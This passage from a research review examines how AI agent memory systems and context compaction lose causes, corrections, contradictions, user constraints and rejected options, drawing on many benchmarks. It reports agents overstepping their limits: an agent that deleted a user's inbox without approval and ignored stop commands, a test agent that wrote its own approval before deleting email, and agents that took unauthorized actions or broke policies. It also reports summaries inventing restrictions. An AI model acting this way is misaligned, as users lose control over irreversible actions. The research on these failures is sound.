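| Mem0 | 26.5% | 20.1% |
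| MEM1, which repeatedly compresses the history | 14.3% | 11.8% |

Compressed memories did badly on Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, but the results give no sign that the memories tested lose causes more readily than sequence. Compared with the full history, Mem0 lost 25 points on causal questions and 41 on questions about timing and sequence. Embedding search lost only 2 and 13 points, respectively. Zhao and colleagues still conclude that existing memories fail to capture causal information and rely too heavily on similarity search.

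One experiment in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, did separate writing from search. Qwen answered 46% of the questions correctly when it received the original steps that contained the evidence. Accuracy fell to between 27% and 37% when it received the same steps as each memory system had stored them, and to between 20% and 26% when the system also had to find them. For three of the four systems tested, most of the loss came from writing. But the results don't separate causal questions from the rest, so they can't show how many causes were lost.

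AMA-Agent stores a causality graph. For each action, an LLM reads what the agent observed before and after, then records the important states and draws a directed edge from each cause to its effect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the graph with an embedding search over the original text, accuracy on causal questions fell from 61% to 48%. Accuracy on questions about timing and sequence fell about as much, from 62% to 48%, so the graph helped with both kinds of question.

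The causal edges probably explain only part of the benefit. In a sample of 200 questions, the system followed edges through the graph for just 10%. Even if it would have failed all of those without the edges, they account for at most 10 of the 14 points by which average accuracy fell. The rest may come from the LLM's cleaner descriptions of each state. *Memory Matters More* (2026) describes another graph, CompassMem, with edges for both causality and temporal order. To measure what causal edges add, an experiment would have to remove only those edges from the graph.

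Chen and colleagues provide a little more evidence about writing memories. When their LLM changed the extraction prompt to keep each complete interaction in one memory, scores on questions about time rose by 3.4 points. Splitting interactions into separate facts lowered those scores by 6.9 points, because values became detached from the events that produced them, but raised scores on questions with missing or contradictory evidence by 12.9 points.

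### Mistaking sequence for cause

Chen and colleagues also found a case in which improving chronology made causal reasoning worse. Their LLM generated instructions for the answering model to arrange events in chronological order. Scores on questions about time rose by 5.6 points, but scores on questions with missing or contradictory evidence fell by 9.4 points because the answering model began treating earlier events as the causes of later ones. This is a use failure because only the answering instructions changed.

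A second revision told the model to assert a cause only if the history stated one. Scores on questions with missing or contradictory evidence rose by 8.2 points, but the model then rejected some valid questions about sequence, and scores on questions about time fell by 4.3 points. A third revision applied each rule only to the questions it suited, and both scores rose. The question sets used for these revisions were small, with at most 32 questions on missing or contradictory evidence, so the 9.4-point drop amounts to about three questions. In the clinic, an agent that asserts unstated causes could report that the technician's visit on 9 March caused the manager's order that day, which the record doesn't establish.

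In *EMBER-Bench*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can trace an action back to the event that explains it. They filmed 189 household tasks from the point of view of the person doing them. In many of these, something goes wrong or someone else moves an object, which changes what the person should do later. Models watched the history and had to choose either the right next action or the past event that made a given action necessary. The best of 16 models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, got 61.2% right overall, while two people averaged 98.3%.

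The models had the video of everything up to the decision, so the benchmark tests reasoning rather than compression, but one of its experiments bears on what a memory should contain. For 151 decisions, Cai and colleagues gave six models a timestamped written log of the completed actions as well as the video. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Adding notes on each problem's cause and consequences raised it by another 13.0 points. People wrote these notes, and an agent's own notes might be less accurate.

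But knowing the cause wasn't enough to choose the right action. Across the 16 models, accuracy on the next action was 33.6% when a model had correctly identified the relevant past event and 34.2% when it hadn't. Prompting models to first consider whether past events still affected the situation raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy on these decisions from 47.0% to 55.0%, but made no significant difference for the two Qwen models tested. An agent at the clinic could likewise remember that a faulty sensor caused the move and still fail to work out what that means for the stock in April.

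## What happens to contradictions, whether resolved or not?

The clinic's record contradicts itself about fridge A. The sensor read 9 °C on 5 March, and four days later a technician found that the fridge had been at 4 °C all along. Most long records contain contradictions, but few come with a technician's report. They fall into three kinds:

- In an explicit correction, someone says that an earlier statement was wrong or is out of date, as the technician did.
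- In an implied change, a new event makes an old statement untrue, but nobody mentions the old statement. Suppose a nurse writes on 25 March that the staff now keep their lunches in fridge A. The fridge is no longer suitable for vaccines, though the message doesn't mention them.
- In an open conflict, nothing in the record shows which statement is right. Suppose a supplier's leaflet says that opened vials last 28 days, and the clinic's wall chart says 14.

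### What a correction leaves behind

After the technician's report, the agent might seem to need only the right temperature. But later decisions can depend on more than that:

| Information | In the clinic | A decision that may need it |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | Fridge A is at 4 °C. | Whether the fridge can take a delivery |
| Old value and its dates | The agent's memory held a reading of 9 °C from 5 to 9 March. | Whether the agent was right to move the stock |
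| Reason for the change | The sensor was faulty. | Whether to trust its next reading |
| Conclusions from the old value | "The doses in fridge A got too warm." | Whether to throw the doses away |

The false reading still explains why the stock is in fridge B. If the memory just replaces 9 °C with 4 °C, it shows that the agent moved vaccines out of a fridge at a safe temperature for no reason. An agent reading this in April might suspect some other fault in fridge A, or decide that the move was a mistake and reverse it.

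The reason for the change also determines what the old value means. If the fridge had really warmed up and someone had repaired it, the 9 °C reading would have been true for a while and some doses might be spoiled. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes P-Mem, a system that labels a value "superseded" if it was true until something changed and "contradicted" if it was wrong from the start.

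Many systems don't make this distinction. *LEDGER* (Islam, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) presents a memory that dates each value by the messages that introduced and replaced it. Like Graphiti, it would report that fridge A was at 9 °C on 6 March.

### Overwriting, appending and marking as superseded

A memory system can handle the technician's correction in three ways:

| Policy | Temperatures in the store after 9 March | Main risk |
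|---|---|---|
| Overwrite | 4 °C | Nothing explains the move, and the system can't undo a mistaken update. |
| Append | 4 °C, 9 °C and 4 °C, with equal status | The model has to work out which is current every time. |
| Mark as superseded | 4 °C as current, and 9 °C with a label saying it no longer holds | The label does nothing if the search ignores it. |

Appending loses nothing when the memory is written, but it makes later mistakes more likely, partly because similarity search returns old values as readily as new ones. *TEPA* (2026) compares policies on a task from the MemoryAgentBench benchmark that presents numbered statements, with later ones replacing earlier ones about the same fact. A store that only appended scored 58.3%, and one that kept only the latest value of each fact scored 89.0%.

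The problem gets worse as a fact changes more often. Qin and Lu told a small model, Qwen3-4B, that an object had moved one or more times, and mixed these messages with others about four different objects. They then asked where the object was. In one version, P-Mem had recorded the current location as each message arrived. In the others, the model worked it out from the ten messages most similar to the question:

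| Number of moves | Current location recorded | Ten messages | Ten messages with order numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 42.9% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.0% | 64.3% |

The search nearly always found the necessary messages. When the model received only the messages about the right object, in the right order, it scored 94.3% even after eight moves. So most of its errors came from selecting and ordering the messages, which a stronger model would probably do better.

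Overwriting avoids this problem but loses the history. Islam and colleagues simulated coding projects in which facts changed over time, such as which database a service used, and asked 93 questions about earlier dates. Mem0, which overwrites, answered 27 correctly, their own system, LEDGER, answered 69, and a model reading the full history answered 74. The systems also differ in how they extract and search for facts, so overwriting may not account for the whole gap. Islam and colleagues designed the test as well as LEDGER.

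An overwritten value is also unavailable if the update turns out to be wrong. Qin and Lu gave several memory systems a false update and later a message that retracted it without repeating the original value. P-Mem restored the original in every case where it had stored the false update, while a version that deleted old values never did. At the clinic, if the technician had reported only that the sensor was faulty, an overwriting memory would have lost the nurse's estimate of 4 °C and had no temperature to go back to.

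A memory system needs to keep old values and be able to make them current again. In Qin and Lu's test, Graphiti, the graph memory behind Zep, kept the original value but never restored it, because it has no operation for reopening an entry it has marked as invalid.

A system can also mark too many messages as superseded. Qin and Lu's system removed every retrieved message that it judged a later one had superseded. On 78 LongMemEval-S questions about changed facts, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 65.4%, although outdated answers to questions about superseded facts also fell, from 23.6% to 10.9%. Across all 500 questions, accuracy fell from 52.6% to 45.6%. Qin and Lu attribute this overall drop to counting questions, such as how many films a user has watched, because the system treated each new film as a replacement for the last. But those questions account for only about 13 of the 35 lost answers,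 so the system must have removed useful messages for other questions too.

*TASK Memory* (2026) reports mixed results from linking old values to new ones. In the simplest version of its system, automatic links raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 150 revised facts from 33% to 79%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the links eliminated outdated answers, previously 13% of the total, but accuracy fell from 70% to 59%.

Developers may not know which policy their memory product follows. Murshed found that an early release of Mem0 decided whether to update or delete existing memories when a new one arrived, but that release 2.0.11 no longer does this.

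### An old value beside its correction

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for keeping old values out of the prompt. A model was given 74 MemoryAgentBench questions about facts that had changed once, each with four numbered statements. One version had the current statement and three unrelated ones, and the other had the outdated statement in place of one of the unrelated ones. The prompt included the rule that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced lower-numbered ones.

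Both models answered every question correctly when the current statement appeared with only unrelated ones. When the outdated statement was included, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 cases where an answer became wrong, the model gave the outdated value. These are use failures, since the context contained both the correction and a rule for recognizing it.

The outdated values often matched general knowledge, while the corrections were invented. In a question about who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, the outdated answer was Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, and the "current" one was Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore come from the models' prior knowledge, and the effect could be smaller for facts outside that knowledge, such as a fridge temperature.

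In Murshed's test, which used real changes, old versions also did harm, but adding the year to each statement removed almost all of it. Statement numbers helped Qwen2.5-7B much less in Poikarayil and colleagues' experiment, so a label may not be enough for every model.

The layout of the history also matters. In Spencer's *Ground Truth First* (2026), the model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when old and new values appeared as separate dated entries, and 79 when the old values appeared within a sentence about the current one. For fridge A, such a sentence could read, "The fridge is at 4 °C; a faulty sensor showed 9 °C on 5 March."

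But combining values in one entry doesn't always help. In Murshed's test, GLM-4.6 managed a memory called LangMem and merged successive values into chronologies. Using that memory, Qwen 2.5 14B answered 61.3% of questions correctly, compared with 83.3% when it had managed the memory itself.

These results support removing outdated values from what the model reads, but not from the store. Murshed warns against overwriting when the history itself is the record, as in audits or disputes about a person. Someone investigating the clinic's move would need the 9 °C reading, its date and the technician's report.

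A system can meet both needs by storing the old value and returning it only when a question concerns the past. Answering "How warm is fridge A?" doesn't require the false reading, but answering "Why is the stock in fridge B?" does. The system then has to tell these two kinds of question apart. LEDGER uses an LLM to match each question to stored facts, and 20 of its 47 failures on the coding questions occurred because the LLM found no match.

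LEDGER keeps a fact's history unless the user asks it to forget the fact. It then erases all past values and keeps only a note that it deleted something. When a deletion request described the fact without identifying the original message, LEDGER passed no deleted values to the model. The Mem0 set-up passed deleted values for 18 questions, although Islam and colleagues had not connected Mem0 in a way that let it act on such requests directly.

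### Agents that rewrite their own notes

An agent that keeps short notes has little room for old values, so it has to overwrite them. Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, tested how well models do this. A model read one session at a time, rewrote notes of at most 300 characters, and never saw the session again. It then answered a question about a fact that had changed. The test used 78 LongMemEval questions, with only the two or so relevant sessions for each:

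| Model | With the sessions in view | With its notes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 77% |

Patel then gave GPT-4.1 mini about 48 sessions per question, most of them irrelevant. On 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28%. Raising the limit on the notes to about 7,150 characters left accuracy at 28%, as four answers became right and four became wrong. Patel concludes that the failure comes from the length of the history, not the size of the notes, but 25 questions are too few to rule out a considerable benefit from more space.

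The experiment also doesn't show that changed facts are harder to keep than others, because it doesn't compare them with facts that stayed the same. In both errors that Patel describes, the model answered that it had no information. For example, GPT-5.4 failed to answer where someone called Rachel had moved. These errors look like ordinary write-time loss, not confusion between an old value and a new one.

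Training may help. Patel rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, for answering invented questions with current values, and the number of the 78 real questions it answered correctly rose from 7 to 13. This was a single training run, and the final score was still only 17%. For deployed systems, Patel cites an OpenAI test of how well ChatGPT's memory updates outdated information. The success rate was 75.1%, up from 9.4% in 2024.

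### Conclusions drawn from the old value

Suppose that on 5 March the agent also stored the conclusion that the doses in fridge A had become too warm to use. Correcting the temperature record doesn't correct this conclusion, so the clinic could still throw away good vaccines.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of harm with a simulated supply-chain assistant. The assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and stored yes/no conclusions based on them. The researchers later corrected the wrong facts. Accuracy on related questions was 90.7% when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when they removed it.

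Not every conclusion that used a corrected fact becomes wrong. Let F(X) be the right conclusion given the facts X, and let y be the conclusion in memory. If a correction changes the facts from X₁ to X₂, the right conclusion changes when F(X₁) ≠ F(X₂), but the memory needs repair only when

y ≠ F(X₂).

The two conditions can differ because the agent may have reasoned badly in the first place. In the simulation, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

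A memory can therefore record fewer links without missing the conclusions that need repair. Suppose the clinic can accept a large delivery if at least two of its four fridges work. The agent believes that A, B and C work and that D doesn't, so it stores "yes". B and C alone guarantee this answer, and Chae and colleagues call such a set a certificate. If the agent learns that A is broken, the answer is still "yes". If it then learns that B is broken too, the link from B triggers a new check, and the agent has to look at all four fridges to find that the answer is now "no".

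Recording only the facts that would have changed the answer on their own doesn't work. With three working fridges, no single failure changes the answer, so the memory would contain no links and would miss the problem after the second failure.

Chae and colleagues had an LLM choose which facts supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the LLM's links led to about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but to 95% to 100% of those that needed repair. Random links, with the same numbers of correct and incorrect links per conclusion as the LLM's, led to about two-thirds of the conclusions that needed repair. When the system repaired its memory during the simulation, the LLM's links reduced the number of conclusions it had to work out again by about 45%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

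However, one LLM used about 100,000 tokens per simulation to choose the links, while the repairs they avoided would have taken only about 2,500. The approach makes more sense if the system can record links with little extra computation as it works, or if each conclusion takes a lot of effort to reach.

Some chains of lookups also have no redundancy. In MemoryAgentBench questions that require successive lookups, 94% to 100% of the intermediate answers that depended on a changed fact became wrong. In 38 such cases, keeping the outdated intermediate answer lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 92.1% to 55.3%, and deleting it brought accuracy back to 92.1%. The corrected facts in this test matched general knowledge, so the models' prior knowledge can't explain the drop.

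Past actions need different treatment from conclusions. The agent moved the stock to fridge B because of a false reading, but the record that it did so is still true. If a repair system reconsidered the move like a conclusion, it would put the stock back in fridge A, against the manager's order.

### Changes that nobody states

When a user implies a change without stating it, the agent has to notice that an old memory no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios, using conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of the scenarios, the earlier and later statements concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the rest, a change in one thing affects another, as when a user who cycles to work breaks a leg.

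Each scenario has three questions, 1,200 in all. For the lunches in fridge A, they might be:

- A direct question: "Is fridge A still available for vaccines?"
- A question with a false premise: "Which shelf of fridge A should the new vaccines go on?"
- A request that depends on the change: "Where should the delivery go?"

These are the average scores over both halves of the benchmark:

| System | Direct question | False premise | Request |
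|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 81% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, full history | 59% | 4% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22% | 2% | 23% |
| LightMem, a memory system | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| CUPMEM, Chao and colleagues' own system | 90% | 77% | 38% |

Gemini and Qwen recognized outdated information much more often than they acted on the change. Nearly every system also accepted a question's false premise in most cases, so a nurse who asks about shelves in fridge A might get an answer about shelves even if the premise is wrong. Changes were harder to detect when a statement about one thing made a statement about another outdated. On direct questions, Gemini scored 92% when the two conflicting statements concerned the same thing and 69% when they didn't.

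LightMem's failures came mostly from how it stored new information, not from search. When storing it, LightMem found the old memory in 60.5% of cases but identified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of those. It retrieved the new evidence for 68% of the requests but still gave a wrong response to 79% of those.

CUPMEM tries to fix this by having an LLM review old memories, including those about related subjects, whenever new information arrives. The LLM marks each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. But CUPMEM still scored well below Gemini on requests, so marking old memories helped much more with recognizing a change than with acting on it.

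Some of the implied changes are debatable. In one scenario, a user who lives in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion indoors during a spell of dry heat, and the benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved. But the user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible for an agent to ask whether they had moved.

### Conflicts that should stay open

For the opened vials, picking either 28 or 14 days would hide that nobody has settled the question. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 conflicts that the available evidence can't resolve. In 193 of them, a preference depends on the context; in 121, a habit keeps changing; and in 227, sources disagree. The user's request always leaves out the information that would resolve the conflict.

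Yang and colleagues first checked whether memory systems preserved these conflicts. Letta retrieved the full conflict 91.7% of the time and Mem0 did so 69.1% of the time, while A-mem (47.0%) and MemOS (46.2%) managed it in fewer than half of the cases. The systems other than Letta often retrieved facts about the right subject but missed one side of the conflict or the context that explained it. The figures combine write-time loss with retrieval failure, so they don't show how often the missing part was still in the store.

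Keeping contradictory memories did not ensure good advice. Yang and colleagues gave five models the complete memories and had two LLM judges rate the responses from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities. No model reached an average of 15 out of 20, and all five did worst at asking for missing information. When a user's habit kept changing, the models averaged about 0.7 out of 4 on this quality and 3.5 on staying faithful to the memories. They described the changing habits accurately but gave advice without asking for the information needed to tell whether it suited the user now.

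Simple rules don't solve the problem. A majority vote among the memories ended in a tie in 28% of the conflicts that depended on context, and a program that looked for opposing words detected only 18% of all conflicts. Yang and colleagues got better results by having the model first choose how to respond, such as asking, checking a source or suggesting something easy to reverse. With this step, all three models they tested matched their confidence to the evidence better, though Gemini 3.1 Pro improved little overall. The agent at the clinic could use the 14-day limit while it asks the manager which limit applies, since the only risk is wasting some vaccine.

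An explicit label for open conflicts also makes them easier to settle later. Qin and Lu gave several memory systems two conflicting reports of an object's location, followed by unrelated messages and then a check that settled the question. P-Mem flagged the conflict every time, and the model gave the right location after the check in 97.9% of cases. With the original messages alone, the model detected the conflict in 96.4% of cases but gave the right location after the check in only 57.1%.

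Flagging every disagreement would make an agent much less useful, though. *StateFuse* (2026) compares memories on 282 MemoryAgentBench questions where a newer statement settles the conflict. Accuracy was 97.5% whether a memory kept only the latest value or both values, but only some of the memories that kept both showed the model that a conflict existed. Accuracy fell to 64.9% when the model had to decline to answer if it saw a conflict.

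LEDGER goes too far in the other direction. If a less trusted source contradicts a more trusted one, LEDGER keeps the less trusted claim for audits but never shows it to the model. It ranks documents below users, so if the manager had once mentioned the 28-day limit, the agent would never learn from its memory that the wall chart gave a different limit.

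## Do instructions, prohibitions and rejected options survive?

The manager's 9 March order to move nothing back until told doesn't conflict with anything else in the record. It is a side constraint, a user's standing instruction on how the agent may do a task. Losing it wouldn't change the agent's task, only the permitted ways of doing it.

That makes side constraints easy to lose in a summary meant for continuing a task. The model writing the summary tends to keep the goal, the progress and the next step because the agent needs them to continue, but the agent can continue without the manager's order. If the summary omits where the stock is, the agent can ask someone to look in the fridges, but that won't reveal the order. The manager gave it once, and it makes no difference until a delivery arrives or someone suggests moving the stock. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks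 Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that compaction in real coding sessions lost about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone, but only 6% of requirements for what to build.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, without asking her (Fortune, 2026). Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post of hers that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. This had worked on a small test inbox, but Yue wrote that her real one was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Her diagnosis can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also carried on after she repeatedly told it to stop.

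Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it using the same prompt as OpenClaw. A script then sent messages such as "Keep going", which didn't approve any deletions.

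In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, each continued five times.

Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions, but only to 13. In one of these, the agent itself wrote what looked like an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool. The constraint was in the context, so these are failures to use it. The summaries may have contributed, because at least one had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. The deletion tool also had no approval check to stop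 the agent.

### How many constraints survive compaction?

To measure such losses more widely, Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPact. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as never putting the user's phone number in a file. They added each one to the first user message of 50 histories in each of three scenarios (chat, tool use and research). The histories were about 100,000 tokens long, and compaction shortened them 182-fold on average. An LLM judge checked whether each constraint was still in the summary, even if reworded. On a sample of 50, its verdicts all matched a person's.

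| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
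| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

On average, the methods kept 17% of the constraints, including a program that shortens text by deleting tokens, which kept none. But this average depends heavily on which methods are included. The four combinations of open model and prompt averaged 9%, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were about twice as long.

The prompt also makes a large difference. OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints and preferences, while Anthropic's default covers the current state, next steps and lessons. The section helped with tool use and research but not with chat, where each history joined about 128 separate conversations. Few real chats change subject that often, so the chat scores probably understate retention in real chats. Adding an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint raised retention in chat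 from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3.

Retention also depended on the history and on how the user gave the constraint:

- **Length.** With tool-use histories of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%. Summaries were about the same length however long the history was.
- **Position.** With gpt-oss and OpenClaw's prompt, tool-use summaries kept 36% of constraints from the start of the history, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Halving the history raised the first figure to 59% but left the last almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that constraints survive better when they are close to the request for a summary, which comes at the end.
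- **Repetition.** Stating a constraint in up to ten places helped a lot, but beyond about 30 there was no further gain.
- **Wording.** With gpt-oss and Anthropic's prompt, retention in tool use was 9.1% for a plain constraint, 18.5% with "For the rest of this session" in front, 22.0% with "This is an important constraint", and 24.1% with both.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real GitHub issues, using records of coding agents that worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than it did in the other scenarios, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

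### Whether the model follows the constraint

ConPact also tests behavior. After compaction, a model gets a request and chooses between two responses, one of which breaks the constraint. Since it will sometimes choose correctly by luck or habit, Wang and colleagues define

effective retention = (c − b) / (u − b).

Here c is the share of correct choices after compaction, b is the share with a full history that never contained the constraint, and u is the share when the constraint comes straight after the summary. A score of 1 means compaction did no harm compared with restating the constraint, and 0 means the constraint had no effect.

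For gpt-oss with OpenClaw's prompt in tool use, c was 60.7%, b was 46.1% and u was 98.4%. Effective retention was therefore (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1), or about 28%.

But even with the full, uncompacted history and the constraint in its original place, the model chose correctly only 65.1% of the time, an effective retention of 36%. Compaction therefore accounts for only 4.4 points of the 37.7-point gap between c and u in this case. Most of the gap arises because the model often fails to apply a constraint from 100,000 tokens earlier, even when it is still in the context.

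Compaction did more harm in a test where the model wrote its own replies and tool calls. For six of the constraints, the model complied 73.4% of the time with the full history and 31.8% after compaction. These figures exclude replies that the judge couldn't classify.

The constraints from GitHub had less effect on models' choices. After the token-deleting program had removed almost all of these constraints, models still chose correctly 80% of the time, so most of those questions must have been answerable without them.

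### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues address this by keeping constraints in a list outside the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any instruction meant to last. After compaction, the system puts the whole list below the summary. The list retained 90.3% of constraints in chat, 93.7% in tool use and 95.1% in research, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Finding a constraint is evidently much easier in a single message than in 100,000 tokens.

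However, the list takes constraints only from user messages, so it would miss one in a document or an email that the agent reads. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the small model adds constraints but doesn't remove them, so the manager's order would stay on the list after the manager lifted it. They also measured compliance by asking a single question straight after the list. An agent that works for longer has more chances to break a constraint, as the inbox agent did after its reminder.

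### Company policies

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested a similar loss with workplace policies, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. Each of nine tasks had a policy early in the history, then a stretch of routine work, and finally a request that would break the policy. Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models. With the policy in the full history, no model ever broke it. The other results were:

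| Model | Violations with no policy given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 30% |

Chen suggests that compacting a policy can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek and Kimi had more violations after compaction than with no policy. With 27 runs in each cell, though, those differences could be due to chance.

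The evidence that the missing policy causes the violations is strong. Among compacted histories that an LLM judge checked, models broke the policy in 38% of the 315 without it and in none of the 90 with it. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the policy, and it broke the policy 60% of the time. When Chen put the policy back into the same summary, the violations stopped.

Compaction raised violations by 50 points for policies specific to an organization, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing someone's social security number. Models mostly follow the general rules without being told. The manager's order is specific to the clinic, so if the summary leaves it out, the model can't recover it from training.

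Results also depend on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke policies in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The agent matters too. With the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude broke policies in 33% of runs and DeepSeek in 93%, so Chen's conclusion that only the summarizer matters is too strong. The software also affected GLM's results. With the summarizer supplied by LangMem, GLM broke the policies in 14 of 20 runs (70%).

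Chen set a tight word limit for the summaries, which makes losses more likely. Cutting the limit from 300 words to 15 reduced the share of summaries that kept the policy from 88% to 23%. Restoring the policy word for word after each compaction eliminated violations in the main test and took about 47 tokens. As with ConPact's list, this works only if the system recognizes which sentences are policies.

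### Permissions and restrictions that nobody gave

A summary can also add rules. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared summaries by two small open models with a list of what each simulated task allowed. Two AI readers confirmed a false restriction in 1.2% of one model's summaries and 2.4% of the other's, and a false permission in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. They read only summaries that a program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

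False permissions are rarer but more dangerous. In one task, someone approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary mentioned only the approval. Agents that continued from summaries with false permissions took unauthorized actions in 24 of 120 runs. When Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral text, that fell to 7 of 120. The drop was smaller in a later set of runs, from 17 to 11 of 48.

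Many of the false restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agent's instructions, "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one stating that only the rules or the user's request could require approval, false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

### Rejected options

A summary can lose a rejected option as easily as a side constraint. Suppose the clinic's agent ruled out the staff-room fridge on 5 March because the power there goes off at night. If its summary records only the move to fridge B, the staff-room fridge will look like a good place for the April delivery.

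There is little evidence on how often rejected options survive compression. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports complaints from users of coding agents that compaction revives approaches they had already rejected. But no experiment seems to have planted rejected options in a record and counted how many survive along with the reasons for rejecting them.

The closest evidence comes from Woolford and Suzuki's study of one coding session. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B had to make sure that text copied from a terminal would paste cleanly. It first doubted that it could change the program's built-in copy function, then worked out that it could and chose that approach over an alternative. After compaction, it told the user that the approach was impossible and built a workaround.

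Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the compaction. The agent kept to its chosen approach in all 15 runs without compaction but in only 13 of 35 with the default summary. With GPT-6.1 Terra in its place, the figure was 0 of 20. The agent had given its decision only in its reasoning, which the software doesn't pass to the summarizer. Of Qwen's 35 summaries, 26 stated flatly that the approach wouldn't work. With Woolford and Suzuki's compaction method, which keeps the agent's visible messages word for word and lets it look up its earlier reasoning, Qwen kept to the approach in 24 of 35 runs.

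In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent raised the same kind of doubt again, but each time it soon settled it the same way. An agent can easily rediscover the doubt by rereading the code, but working out the answer again is harder. A summary that keeps only the choice may therefore not stop the agent from reversing it.

Storing failures helps only if the agent understood why it failed. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a search system that records dropped lines of inquiry and rejected claims, with advice on what to do instead. But in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), where agents retried visual puzzles after getting stuck, 79% of retries ended in the same dead end, and having the full history didn't help. The agents had run out of free holes, but none of their 24 summaries identified this as the cause. Instead, they blamed problems such as a click that hadn't registered.

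An agent may retry a rejected option even when its instructions include the correct reason for rejecting it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that a research agent tried training a model for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions said that this caused overfitting and should not be tested again.

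## Do memory benchmarks detect these losses?

Researchers found most of the losses described so far by planting a particular detail, such as a doubt or a prohibition, and then looking for it. Memory benchmarks usually just measure the share of questions about a history that an agent answers correctly.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, write this process as a chain. A system extracts memories from a dialogue D, updates its store M, searches the store with a question q, and passes the results to a model, which gives an answer y:

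M = U(E(D)), y = A(R(M, q), q)

Here E is extraction, U updating, R retrieval and A the answering model. If y is wrong, any of the four could be responsible, and the score doesn't show which.

A correct answer can also be misleading, because the test question may help the agent find the record. A test might ask the clinic's agent, "Did the manager say anything about moving stock back?" That question contains the words a search needs to find the manager's order, but a request to put away a delivery doesn't. The agent could therefore pass the test and still disobey the order on 1 April.

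Memory faults also don't always show up in the answers. Islam and colleagues gave a model the full history, including values the user had asked it to forget. The model received such a value in 46 tests but repeated it in only 4, so checking the answers alone would have missed the other 42.

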